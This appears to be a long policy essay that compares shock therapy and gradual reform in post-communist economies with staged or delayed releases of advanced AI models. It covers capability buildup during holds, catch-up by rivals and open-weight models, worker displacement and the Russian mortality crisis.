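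Popov reached a different result by separating the slump from the recovery. Among 28 countries, including China, Vietnam and Mongolia, the extent of liberalisation had no significant effect on output between 1989 and 1996 once he allowed for other causes. Three factors accounted for most of the differences: how badly central planning had distorted a country's industry and trade, how high inflation was, and how strong the rule of law was relative to the level of democracy. A regression built around them explained 83% of the variation. During the recovery, from 1995, countries that liberalised more tended to grow faster. With only 28 countries and many possible explanations, such results can depend on which variables the economist includes, though Popov's held up when he moved the dividing date.

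Popov explains the slump with a small model. New prices make some industries uncompetitive, and their machines are useless elsewhere, so new industries can grow only as fast as the country can invest. If *N* is the initial output of the doomed industries, *a* the share of it that disappears each year, *C* the output of the competitive industries, *s* the share of output that goes into net investment and *k* the extra output from each unit invested, then total output in year *n* is

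*Y*(*n*) = [*C*(*n* − 1) + *N*(1 − *a*)^*n*] / (1 − *ks*).

Popov sets the doomed industries at 20% of output, net investment at 10% and *k* at one third. If the doomed industries close at once, output takes seven years to return to its old level. If they shrink by 30% a year, output dips by less than 4% and has roughly recovered by the fifth year. If they shrink by 10% a year, as their machines wear out, output never falls. Popov estimates that in some countries up to half the economy suddenly became uncompetitive. With his other assumptions unchanged, a country that closed half its economy at once would need about 20 years to recover.

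The model is a clear statement of the gradualist case, but it cannot test that case because its assumptions give speed no possible advantage. In the model, the old industries keep producing without subsidies or new investment, and nobody uses the delay to block the next reform. Workers also change jobs at no cost, which leaves out most of what made the transitions painful.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in all these comparisons. Heybey and Murrell, in *The Relationship between Economic Growth and the Speed of Liberalization During Transition*, found that over the first four years of transition, a country's starting conditions affected growth much more than its policy changes did. They also found that early growth affected liberalisation. If growth makes it easier for governments to keep reforming, successful countries will look like committed reformers even if their reforms did little.

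*Does Reform Work?* (Babetskii and Campos, 2007), an early review of 43 studies of reform and growth, found mixed results. About a third of the estimates were positive and statistically significant, a third were negative and significant, and the rest were not significant. Studies that controlled for institutions and starting conditions were less likely to find a benefit.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Babecký and Havránek (2013), in *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, pooled 537 estimates from 60 studies of 26 countries and separated immediate effects from lasting ones. By their rough calculation, a typical reform lowered growth by about 0.4 percentage points in the first year and raised it by about 0.3 points a year in the long run, so the gains outweighed the losses fairly soon. Opening the economy to foreign trade and capital brought early losses about 20% smaller and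 later gains about 40% larger than other reforms did.

This is probably the best summary of whether reform was worthwhile, but it provides little evidence about how fast to reform. A country that made the same reform three years later would have postponed both the loss and the gain. Comparing a big bang with gradualism requires knowing whether ten reforms in one year cause greater losses than ten reforms over ten years, which an average effect per reform can't show. The cross-country evidence therefore supports reforming more strongly than it supports reforming all at once.

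### Why Russia and China make a poor experiment

Poland and Vietnam both freed their prices at least as abruptly as Russia did, but Poland recovered after two years and Vietnam never had a recession. These two cases undermine the simple contrast that critics of shock therapy often draw, in which Russia reformed quickly and collapsed while China reformed slowly and boomed.

The condition of the state better explains much of the difference. Popov defines a strong state as one that can enforce its rules by collecting taxes, upholding contracts and containing crime. China reformed in steps and Vietnam freed its prices all at once, but both kept a strong government throughout, and both grew. In the Soviet Union, the state's capacity to enforce its rules was already failing in the late 1980s, before Gaidar freed any prices. Roland agrees that this capacity mattered a great deal, but he leaves open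 whether Russia's reforms made the collapse worse by giving away state assets and eroding tax revenue, which would make the state's weakness partly a result of the policy.

The Soviet bloc also broke up, a shock that China never faced. Factories lost suppliers and customers who were suddenly in foreign countries, and Comecon, the bloc's trading system, collapsed in 1991. Economists have often treated this loss of trade as the largest cause of the region's slump, but Balcerowicz doubts that it can explain Russia's. Russia depended less than its neighbours on exports to other socialist countries, and it gained when it could charge them world prices for its oil and gas. Lost trade better explains the slump in the Baltic states. Because they reformed quickly and suffered a huge trade shock at the same time, their deep slump is weak evidence against fast reform.

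China also started with a very different economy from Russia's. Most of its workers were poor farmers, and the government could raise their output simply by letting families farm for themselves. Balcerowicz calls Chinese agriculture a prime example of a hidden asset that reform could release. Other farmers could move into new factories, so China could build a market economy beside the planned one. Russia's farm sector was much smaller and harder to privatise. Most Russians already worked in industry or services, often in enterprises that no buyer would have wanted at market prices, so a new firm usually had to take workers and materials from an old one.

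Central Europe also had the prospect of joining the European Union, an advantage Roland admits that he and others underestimated at first. Membership was worth some hardship, and the prospect of it let voters and investors see where their country was heading. Even the former communists who returned to power kept to the same course. The fastest reformers were mostly countries with this prospect, so a study that credits their success to speed may be measuring the effect of expected membership. Roland therefore prefers to compare Russia with China, two large countries that had no such prospect. This is a fair reason for the comparison, but all the other differences between the two countries remain.

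Finally, the Soviet Union had tried gradual reform, and it had gone badly. From 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev gave managers of state firms more freedom over output and wages, and allowed small private businesses called cooperatives, but left most prices under state control. Managers raised wages, goods vanished from the shops and the budget deficit grew. According to Popov's summary of a 1992 paper by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, when a weakening state can no longer enforce deliveries at planned prices, suppliers sell to private buyers who pay more, and state factories stop for lack of materials. China could make its firms meet the plan before they sold to other buyers, which the Soviet government could no longer do by 1991.

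So a Chinese-style transition may not have been possible for Russia in 1992. Roland thinks Russia chose badly, but warns that nobody has a convincing account of what would have happened under another policy.

### From reforming economies to releasing models

Comparing a release of AI with these reforms is useful because both can cause dislocation, and a displaced worker faces much the same problem in either case. In Russia the dislocation came from new prices, which exposed factories whose products nobody would buy at their real cost. With AI it would come from machines doing the same work more cheaply.

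Outcomes are uncertain in both settings, even for the people in charge. Reformers did not foresee the slump, and Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed faults that appeared when more staff used the model.

The Cato study found that institutions developed more slowly than markets in every post-communist country. By 2010, the Baltic states had the top score of 4.3 for freeing their economies but only 3.54 for their institutions, even after two decades of work and outside help. The US government likewise began to build a system for reviewing powerful AI models only after Anthropic had announced such a model.

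Other parts of the comparison fail, with different implications for how fast to release AI capabilities. Poland's reformers knew roughly where they were going, because they could visit West Germany and later copy European law. No country has lived with AI that can do most human work, so there is nothing to copy. Confidence about the destination was one of the strongest reasons for moving fast. Without it, the evolutionary school's case for small steps is stronger for AI than it was for Poland.

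Reformers in 1989 could also argue that waiting was hardly an option. Balcerowicz insists that the alternative to transition was gradual decay, because the old system was failing. A society that waits for an AI model loses any benefits the model would have brought in medicine, science or defence against hackers, and that loss may be large. But its existing economy keeps working in the meantime, so a developer has more freedom to wait than Gaidar had.

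The advice to proceed in steps usually assumes that somebody can carry out the plan. *Putty-Clay Politics in Transition Economies* (Lyons, Rausser and Simon, 1996) criticises gradualist models for imagining a single government that chooses a strategy and imposes it on society. It argues that political power in a real transition is soft like putty, and that interest groups fight to shape it before it hardens because the winners will have an advantage for years. China's government came closer than most to the planner in the models. In AI, several competing companies decide when to release capabilities, and a government can restrain only those within its reach. China's success with careful sequencing is therefore weaker support for staged release than it first appears, because a strong state controlled the steps.

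Rivals also matter more in AI than they did in the transitions. Roland describes a "transition tournament" in which the Czech, Hungarian and Polish governments each tried to look like the most advanced reformer to attract foreign investors, but Poland could not free Hungary's prices. An AI company can make a capability available while a competitor is still withholding it, by releasing a model that does the same things. A cautious developer can therefore control when a capability is released only while it stays ahead. If its staged release takes longer than its lead lasts, someone else may release the capability suddenly.

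The post-communist countries were also moving towards a roughly fixed goal. A government that freed a tenth of its prices each year would have finished in ten years, and a slower one would have reached much the same place later. AI developers, however, keep improving their models while they decide what to release. If a company's best internal model improves faster than the models available to the public, the gap widens even if the company releases something new every few months. A pace that would have counted as gradual reform in China could then leave the public further behind each year.

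## What builds up and what leaks out during a hold

A developer usually keeps improving a model while withholding it, so a longer hold tends to end in a larger jump in the capabilities available to the public. The jump also depends on how fast the developer progresses and how much of the same capability reaches the public by other routes during the hold.

### The arithmetic of the jump

If capabilities improve at a steady rate *g*, a hold of *h* years builds up a jump of *J* = *g* × *h*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many AI tests into one scale, gives a rough value for *g*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, reports that the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which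 work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

At 14 points a year, a four-month hold builds up about 4.7 points and a two-year hold builds up 28. The smaller jump is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months apart. The larger one is about the difference between the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5. Someone who switched directly from that Sonnet to Fable 5 would have skipped about 20 months of intermediate models.

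A short hold's effect is hard to see in the data because individual models scatter around the trend. For June 2026, Epoch AI's method gave a 90% chance that a new leading model would score between 159 and 167. At the average rate, Mythos Preview's 15-week hold would build up about 4 points, half the width of that range.

The formula assumes that the developer starts level with the best public model. If the withheld model is already a leap beyond it, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, that initial lead must be added to the result. The formula also assumes that the developer releases its latest work. A company that withholds one model for two years and then releases it unchanged has built up no extra capability, and its competitors may have passed it.

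Index points are also a poor measure of what a release will do to people's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A jump of 28 points could therefore transform one occupation and barely affect another.

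### When the withheld model helps to build the next one

Progress may speed up if the developer uses the withheld model for research. The model can find more efficient training methods, which the developer can use to train a better model that finds further improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop must be for progress to accelerate without additional staff or computing power.

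Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given capability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The response of research to capability is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point. Nobody has measured this well.
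- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

The condition therefore holds if one more point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues put the recent figure at roughly 9%. They used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points the company's models had improved since early 2025. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower, but it also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

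Epoch AI's 14 points a year already includes whatever help the laboratories have had from their own models, so a loop that stayed as strong as it is now would not change the simple calculation. A strengthening loop would. If the rate doubles every *d* years, the stored jump is

*J* = *g* × (*d* / ln 2) × (2^(*h*/*d*) − 1).

The last column below uses a doubling time of two years, which is an assumption for illustration and not a forecast.

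| Length of hold | Jump at a steady 14 points a year | Jump if the rate doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 14 | 17 |
| 2 years | 28 | 40 |
| 3 years | 42 | 74 |

Acceleration hardly matters over a four-month hold, but over three years it makes the jump 75% larger, so a developer planning a long hold can't rely on the rate it observed at the start. Withholding also means that only the developer and perhaps a few partners can use the model to speed up their work, whereas researchers at rival companies could use a public model too.

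Some factors could slow the buildup during a hold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow the growth of revenue, which pays for more computing power. Experiments need computing power no matter how capable the model that designs them. The acceleration could also be limited to work that a computer can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. A company that earns nothing from its best model may therefore accumulate less unreleased capability than the formula predicts, unless investors or a government fund it.

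### Rivals and open-weight models

Other developers keep releasing models during a hold. Suppose they reach and release each capability *c* years after the holder first has it. Once the hold has lasted longer than *c*, the public's best model improves as fast as the holder's, and the jump stops growing. The formula becomes

*J* = *g* × min(*h*, *c*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. If rivals catch up in four months, even a two-year hold ends in a jump of about 4.7 points instead of 28.

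Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Eleven weeks later, on 25 June, a source told Axios that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials had already seen GPT-5.6 by then, so OpenAI may have caught up sooner. But the description came from one anonymous source, and GPT-5.6 had not managed a complete browser attack.

Anthropic's lead in general ability was even smaller. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April, scores 161.7 on the ECI, and Fable 5 scores 162.5, a difference well within the margin of error. So the highest ECI score among public models rose by less than a point when the public got Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's main lead was in finding and exploiting software flaws, and most of that capability stayed restricted.

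Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, put a second limit on a hold. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag as the time from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open model's weights. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, no open-weight model had overtaken it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

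Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on the index that Raschka used than Fable 5, the model with which Anthropic ended its hold. By 4 November, then, anyone with enough hardware could download a model with greater general ability than Fable 5. This was 21 weeks after Fable 5's launch and about seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The score does not show whether Kimi could match Mythos at hacking.

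Other measurements give longer lags:

| Source | Measure | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI's two figures are not quite consistent, since 8 points would take nearly seven months at the average rate of progress. This is probably partly because progress comes in steps. If a closed model jumps far past a certain score, an open model that later reaches only that score counts as having matched it. Epoch AI earlier estimated three months and 7 points, so the lag does not appear to have shrunk.

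*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to compare private and public tests. Private tests are probably the better guide to a model's usefulness, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. A range of three to ten months is therefore a fairer summary of the evidence than Raschka's figure alone.

All these lags are counted from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The catch-up time is longer when counted from first internal use, and it could be longer still for a model that outsiders never see.

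### Copying and theft

One reason is distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Anyone who can send the stronger model enough questions can do this. Public release makes it easiest. Restricted access leaves some risk because a partner might misuse its account. If only the developer's staff use the model, outsiders have no answers to collect.

How much Chinese developers depend on distillation is disputed. In the autumn of 2026, three American security agencies acted against the practice, Anthropic made new accusations, and OpenAI published its first report on its countermeasures. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that the earlier Kimi K3's gains came from original design work. 佘 adds that Moonshot improved its model again after the American companies strengthened their defences, and sees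 this as a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, but a claim that absolute is easy to refute. Moonshot could have designed its own architecture and still have learned from other models' answers, including any collected before the defences improved. The model's strength suggests that cutting off distillation would lengthen the lag rather than stop Chinese progress. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that at launch it scored 55 on a general index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

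Unlike the other leaks, theft can defeat a hold without making the eventual release smaller. A thief who keeps a stolen model secret can use it for attacks while the public still has no access to it. METR warns that thieves may also want a laboratory's algorithmic secrets, which they could use to build their own models. METR grants that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection. A developer that announces a withheld model, as Anthropic did, gives up that protection but lets the public prepare.

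Model weights can leak quickly once a developer shares them. Meta began sending LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. Partners who use a model through its developer's servers have no weights to post, so a model shared this way leaks more slowly, though a thief who broke into the servers could still take the weights.

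### Who could hold a capability back, and for how long

A laboratory acting alone can keep a particular model secret for as long as its security holds, but it can probably keep the capability scarce for only two to four months. At the current rate, this means a jump of 2 to 5 points. The lead could last longer in a specialised field, or if the laboratory's model sped up its research much more than rivals' models sped up theirs.

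If all the leading closed laboratories held back together, open-weight developers would limit how long the hold could last. The measured lags suggest a limit of three to ten months, or roughly 4 to 12 points. The hold might last longer, since open-weight developers would have no new public models to study or copy, and catching up is usually easier than leading. Each laboratory would also have a growing reason to leave the group, because the first to release would have the market to itself.

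A state can impose a hold on every company in its territory, including those that publish weights, and it can help protect their models from theft. It has less power over developers abroad. If the United States alone had stopped its companies from releasing anything better than Fable 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have passed that level by November, assuming Moonshot didn't depend on newer American models. One state's hold might therefore last several months longer than one company's, or perhaps a year or two if foreign developers struggled to advance without a leader to follow.

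Storing 28 points or more would probably require a verifiable agreement that included both the United States and China. Because such an agreement would do the most to prevent leaks, it could also produce the largest jump if it ended suddenly. If the agreement also slowed development, less would build up.

### What the Soviet state stored up

The Soviet government owned nearly all the shops and could hold prices down for decades. No AI developer has that kind of control over sellers. When Soviet incomes rose faster than the supply of goods, shortages worsened and households put money they could not spend into the state savings bank. Economists call this repressed inflation, and they call the unspendable money a monetary overhang.

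The overhang grew much as a withheld capability does. Each year, households earned more than they could spend on the available goods, and the excess added to their stock of unspent money. The size of that stock determined how far prices eventually jumped. If households hold *M* roubles but would want to hold only *m* at existing prices, freeing prices should multiply them by about *M*/*m*. For example, prices should roughly double if households hold twice as much money as they want.

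People also got around the price controls by paying more on the black market, and after 1987 the new cooperatives could legally charge more than state shops. These sales absorbed some of the money and gave a rough idea of what goods were worth, but by the end of the 1980s the budget deficit and rising wages were adding money faster than the sales absorbed it. Rivals' releases similarly reduce the jump in AI capability that builds up during a hold and give people advance notice of its size.

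The last Soviet government tried to shrink the overhang in 1991. In January it cancelled the largest banknotes at three days' notice, which removed little money and considerably reduced public trust. In April it decreed retail price increases averaging more than 50%, but also raised wages and benefits to compensate. Shortages returned within months.

Russia freed most prices on 2 January 1992, keeping limits on some essentials such as bread, milk and fuel. Consumer prices were about three and a half times their December level by the end of that month, and about 26 times by the end of the year. Before interest, 1,000 roubles in a savings account bought what about 40 roubles had bought a year earlier. In 1995 the Russian state recognised the lost deposits as a debt, but it has repaid only a small part of their former value.

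The overhang cannot explain all of this. A fixed stock of excess money should cause one large rise in prices, and monthly inflation did fall to about 10% by August. It then climbed back to about 25% because the central bank was lending heavily. Prices rose more than sevenfold after January (26 divided by 3.5), mostly because of new money. So the overhang accounts for much of the initial shock, but policy after the release also helped ruin savings over the year.

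### Whether prices could have risen gradually

*Should price reform proceed gradually or in a "big bang?"*, a paper written while the Soviet Union still existed, tries to explain why shortages often seem to worsen after the first price increases, even though output rises. Its explanation is speculation and hoarding. When people expect another increase, shoppers buy extra before it and sellers keep goods back to sell after it. The public sees emptier shelves and concludes that the reform has failed, which endangers a reformist government before the benefits arrive. The paper presents this as a strong argument against freeing prices gradually in countries such as Poland or the USSR.

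Gaidar had a more immediate argument for freeing prices at once. By late 1991 farms would not sell grain for roubles that bought nothing, and the state could no longer make them deliver it. He also held that the savings were in effect already gone, because the Soviet government had borrowed and spent them. Depositors still had balances in their passbooks, but no goods backed those balances.

Critics reply that the government could have given people something of value to buy with their savings. The economists Stanislav Shatalin and Grigory Yavlinsky and their colleagues drew up the 500 Days plan in 1990. It proposed selling state property such as flats, lorries and small firms to the public, which would have absorbed some of the excess money before the government freed prices in stages. Gorbachev first supported the plan, then backed away. Nobody knows whether enough people would have bought,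 or whether the government would have stopped printing money during the sales.

Hungary is better evidence that gradual freeing could work. It began to loosen price controls in 1968, and by 1990 it had freed most prices and had little unspendable money left. Its inflation peaked at about 35% in 1991, which was painful but far lower than Russia's. Hungary's government, like China's, started freeing prices while it could still enforce the remaining controls.

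The Soviet Union could probably have freed prices gradually if it had started by the mid-1980s, when the monetary overhang was smaller and factory managers still obeyed orders. By the end of 1991 it probably could not. Gaidar's defenders therefore seem right that he had no gradual option left, and his critics seem right that one had existed earlier.

The hoarding argument applies poorly to AI. People who expect a better model next month may delay buying a subscription, but that doesn't cause a shortage. Skills are a closer counterpart to the savings. A student who spends three years training for work that a secret model can already do is building skills that are worth less than they seem, and their apparent value will drop all at once when the model is released. Announcing the model before its release would give the student a chance to choose differently.

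The Soviet timing problem does carry over, because a hold uses up the lead that a staged release depends on. If rivals are four months behind and the hold lasts three months, the developer has one month left for all the stages.

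## Social dislocation and the speed at which people can move

Economists estimate that workers are very slow to leave jobs that machines or imports are taking over. Staging a release over a month would therefore do almost nothing for these workers.

### How fast workers leave disrupted jobs

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, built a model to work out when a government should slow such a change. Their economy consists of "islands", each representing a kind of job, and at first every island pays the same wage. Then a technology arrives that can do the work of some islands, and its cost keeps falling. Wages on those islands fall with it, because no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. Wages elsewhere rise because the economy produces more. Workers on a disrupted island leave at a constant rate α, which reflects the time they need to find an opening or learn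 new skills. The share still there after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−α*t*),

so half have left after ln 2 / α years.

The estimate of α comes from pay. By 2007, the incomes of Americans who had held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerical and factory work, had grown 16% less than those of comparable workers. This gap was about 70% of the relative fall in routine occupations' wages. If these workers could have left routine work easily, they would have escaped most of the fall. An α of 2.7% a year reproduces the 70%. The same reasoning gives 1.8% for Americans whose industries faced Chinese imports. For Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply after 1990, 3% fits the fall in relative wages in the industries that lost protection.

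| Case | Rate per year | Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workers facing Chinese imports | 1.8% | 39 years | 2% | 5% | 16% |
| US workers in routine jobs | 2.7% | 26 years | 3% | 8% | 24% |
| Colombian workers in protected industries | 3% | 23 years | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| Rate needed to justify Colombia's speed | 20% | 3.5 years | 18% | 45% | 86% |

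A half-life of 26 years is more than half a working life, so much of the adjustment happens through retirement. Lehr and Restrepo add 2% a year to account for young people who replace older workers and start in unaffected jobs. That raises the total rate for routine jobs to 4.7% a year and shortens the half-life to about 15 years. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the affected workers would have moved or retired in the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

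These rates may understate how often people move. In the model, a worker who leaves a disrupted job earns the full wage of the new one. But many real workers take a lasting pay cut when they change occupation, so in the earnings data they look much like people who never moved. The difference hardly matters to a government worried about hardship, because both groups lose income.

The rates could also be too high for AI. The model assumes that unaffected jobs stay unaffected, but AI may automate programming before a bookkeeper can retrain as a programmer. The model also leaves out congestion, which Lehr and Restrepo consider an important further reason for gradualism. Colleges and employers can retrain only a limited number of people each year, so each worker would probably move more slowly if millions had to move at once.

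### Taxing the use of a technology and slowing its progress

A government in the model can tax the new technology and return the money to households. The best tax in any year is

τ = Σ (ℓ*w* / *m*) × (χ / χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ln *w* / ∂ln *k*),

where the sum runs over all kinds of job. The first factor is a job's total wages, ℓ*w*, relative to spending on the technology, *m*. The second measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to the workers in that job than to the average person. The third is the percentage by which their wage falls when firms use 1% more of the technology, *k*. The tax should therefore be high while many poor workers are stuck in jobs that the technology is cheapening, and it should fall to zero as they leave.

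For routine jobs, the best tax on automation starts at 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks, and then declines. Without the tax, automation makes disrupted workers 1% to 3% worse off and other workers about 8% better off. The tax improves the disrupted workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduces the other workers' gain by 1 to 2 points.

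Colombia is the closest of the three cases to the economic transitions. President César Gaviria's government first planned to open the country to trade gradually. It sped up because it feared that firms would not believe in a slow reform and that opponents might stop it halfway. Advocates of fast reform in Eastern Europe made similar arguments. Average effective tariffs, which include other barriers and surcharges, fell by 45 percentage points in two years. The best policy in Lehr and Restrepo's model also begins with a large immediate cut, but it keeps some of the extra protection for decades. They estimate that workers in the protected industries had losses of 10% to 12%, which the slower path would have reduced by only a point or two. The model leaves out the political risk that made Gaviria hurry, so it doesn't show whether the slower plan would have survived.

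Another of Lehr and Restrepo's results counts against slowing the technology itself. If it had improved at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower in the case of automation and 0.05% lower in the case of Chinese imports, even with no tax in place. A modest tax discourages the uses in which a machine is barely cheaper than a person, so society loses little, and the revenue goes back to households. Slower progress makes every use more expensive, including the most valuable ones, and raises no revenue.

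Withholding a model is more like slower progress than a tax. It keeps the model from both a hospital that would use it to find cancers and a company that would use it to replace clerks, and it raises no money to compensate the clerks. A government that wants gradual adoption can let the developer release the model and then tax or limit particular uses, but this is difficult because the same subscription may help one worker and replace another.

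The exception in the model is when workers can save. The best policy then keeps automation out entirely for about five years so that they can put money aside and start to move. Lehr and Restrepo point out that this is equivalent to announcing the technology and committing to deploy it gradually from the sixth year. An AI developer could in principle do the same. But the workers in the model know the date, and society loses little by waiting because the technology is only slightly better than they are in the early years. Workers have no reason to prepare for AI capabilities withheld in secret, and society loses much more by waiting if those capabilities are already a large advance.

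The result does not favour a sudden release after a long hold either. Lehr and Restrepo find that rapid progress is most likely to raise welfare without a tax when the technology improves slowly at first and workers move quickly, whereas a hold that ends in one step delivers the whole improvement on the first day.

Beraja and Zorzi (2022) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast, even when judged only on efficiency. A firm that automates today pays the cost now and gets much of the extra output later, once the workers it displaced have become productive elsewhere. It weighs the two as its shareholders would, and they can comfortably wait. The displaced workers need money most in the first years, when they are unemployed or retraining, and they can't borrow enough against their future wages. Automation therefore lowers consumption in the years when these workers can least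 spare it, and firms have no reason to take that into account.

In this model, even a government with no interest in equality would tax automation, slowing it by at least half, and would remove the tax once workers had moved. The gain from the tax is worth about 4% of consumption, or 6% if the government also values equality. Giving each displaced worker $10,000 achieves less, because a single payment runs out before the worker has recovered. The gains are much smaller if households have more savings, so the case for the tax is strongest in countries where displaced people have little to live on.

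The two models differ on what aid can do only because they assume different kinds of aid. Lehr and Restrepo accept that a government would have no reason to slow the technology if it could pay exactly the people who lost out, but they doubt that it can identify them. In the United States, payments from the programme for workers displaced by trade rose by less than one cent for each dollar of income that workers lost to trade.

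### What killed so many Russian men

Dislocation can shorten lives as well as reduce incomes. Deaths in Russia rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994, and male life expectancy fell from 64.2 to 57.6 years. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023) puts the excess deaths across Eastern Europe in the 1990s at around seven million, while UNICEF had estimated 3.26 million. Researchers broadly agree that dangerous drinking was an immediate cause, but disagree about whether rapid reform was behind it.

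Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, blamed mass privatisation for the rise in deaths. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years through vouchers and gifts to insiders. After allowing for price reform, trade reform, incomes and starting conditions, they found that death rates rose by an extra 12.8% in these countries (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). Male unemployment also rose much more there, which suggested a reason for the extra deaths. In countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a union, church or club, the link between mass privatisation and deaths was not statistically significant.

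The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce this result and reported three problems in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). The variable for mass privatisation did not match its published description. The analysis also assumed that privatisation affected deaths immediately, rather than after a year or two, and made no allowance for each country's long-term trend in mortality. Correcting any one of these problems weakened the link substantially, and correcting any two removed it. In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), they also found no sign that privatisation had raised mortality across Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the idea that it affected mortality through unemployment.

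Stuckler, King and McKee (2010), in *Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?*, accused their critics of "data torture", biologically implausible assumptions and failing to declare funding from organisations that supported privatisation. The funding is irrelevant to whether the variable was coded correctly. The lag is more debatable, since a man can drink himself to death within weeks of losing his job, but a new owner may wait a year before cutting jobs. The result is weak evidence because two reasonable changes can remove it, whatever the critics' motives.

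*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) is better suited to the question of speed. It compared 20 towns in European Russia, each dominated by one employer. In ten of them, the main firm transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years. In the other ten, it transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers paired the towns on eight characteristics that could affect mortality, nearly all measured in 1991. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked residents about their parents, siblings and partners, including those who had died.

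The analysis covered 12,086 men aged 20 to 69. Between 1992 and 1998, 11% of men in the fast towns died, compared with 9% in the slow ones. After adjusting for age, education, occupation, poverty, marriage, smoking and drinking, Azarova and colleagues estimated that the death rate was 13% higher in the fast towns, with an interval of 1% to 26%. Adjusting only for age, education and occupation raises the estimate to 17%. This may be the better figure, because losing a job could kill men by leading them to drink, and adjusting for drinking removes that part of the effect. The estimate for women was similar in size, but too few women died to distinguish it from zero.

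Two checks support the result. Death rates did not differ between the two groups of towns from 1985 to 1991, before privatisation, and there was also no gap among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s. But there were only 20 towns, and the officials who privatised a firm quickly may have differed in other ways from those who went slowly. The study also relied on people remembering how much a relative drank some 20 years earlier.

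The main rival explanation is that many of the men who died in the early 1990s were heavy drinkers whom Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign had kept alive for a few more years. The campaign began in 1985, raised alcohol prices and cut official sales by as much as two thirds. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, used regional records for 1970 to 2000 and found that the campaign prevented about 400,000 deaths a year, or 24% of the earlier death rate. Deaths fell most during the campaign, and rose most in the 1990s, in the regions where people had drunk the most. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had economic reforms but no such campaign, and their death rates followed a very different path.

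Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, replied that the pattern came mostly from Siberia and the Far East. When they removed a group of eastern regions with about 20% of Russia's population, the rebound largely disappeared from the rest, although the harder-drinking regions there still had extra deaths in 1994 and 1995. Because they chose the eastern group partly by leaving out one region at a time to see which ones affected the result most, their test is better evidence that the finding is fragile than that it is false. They also reran the study of 20 towns, which three of the four researchers had worked on, and found that the effect of fast privatisation remained when they allowed for alcohol policy.

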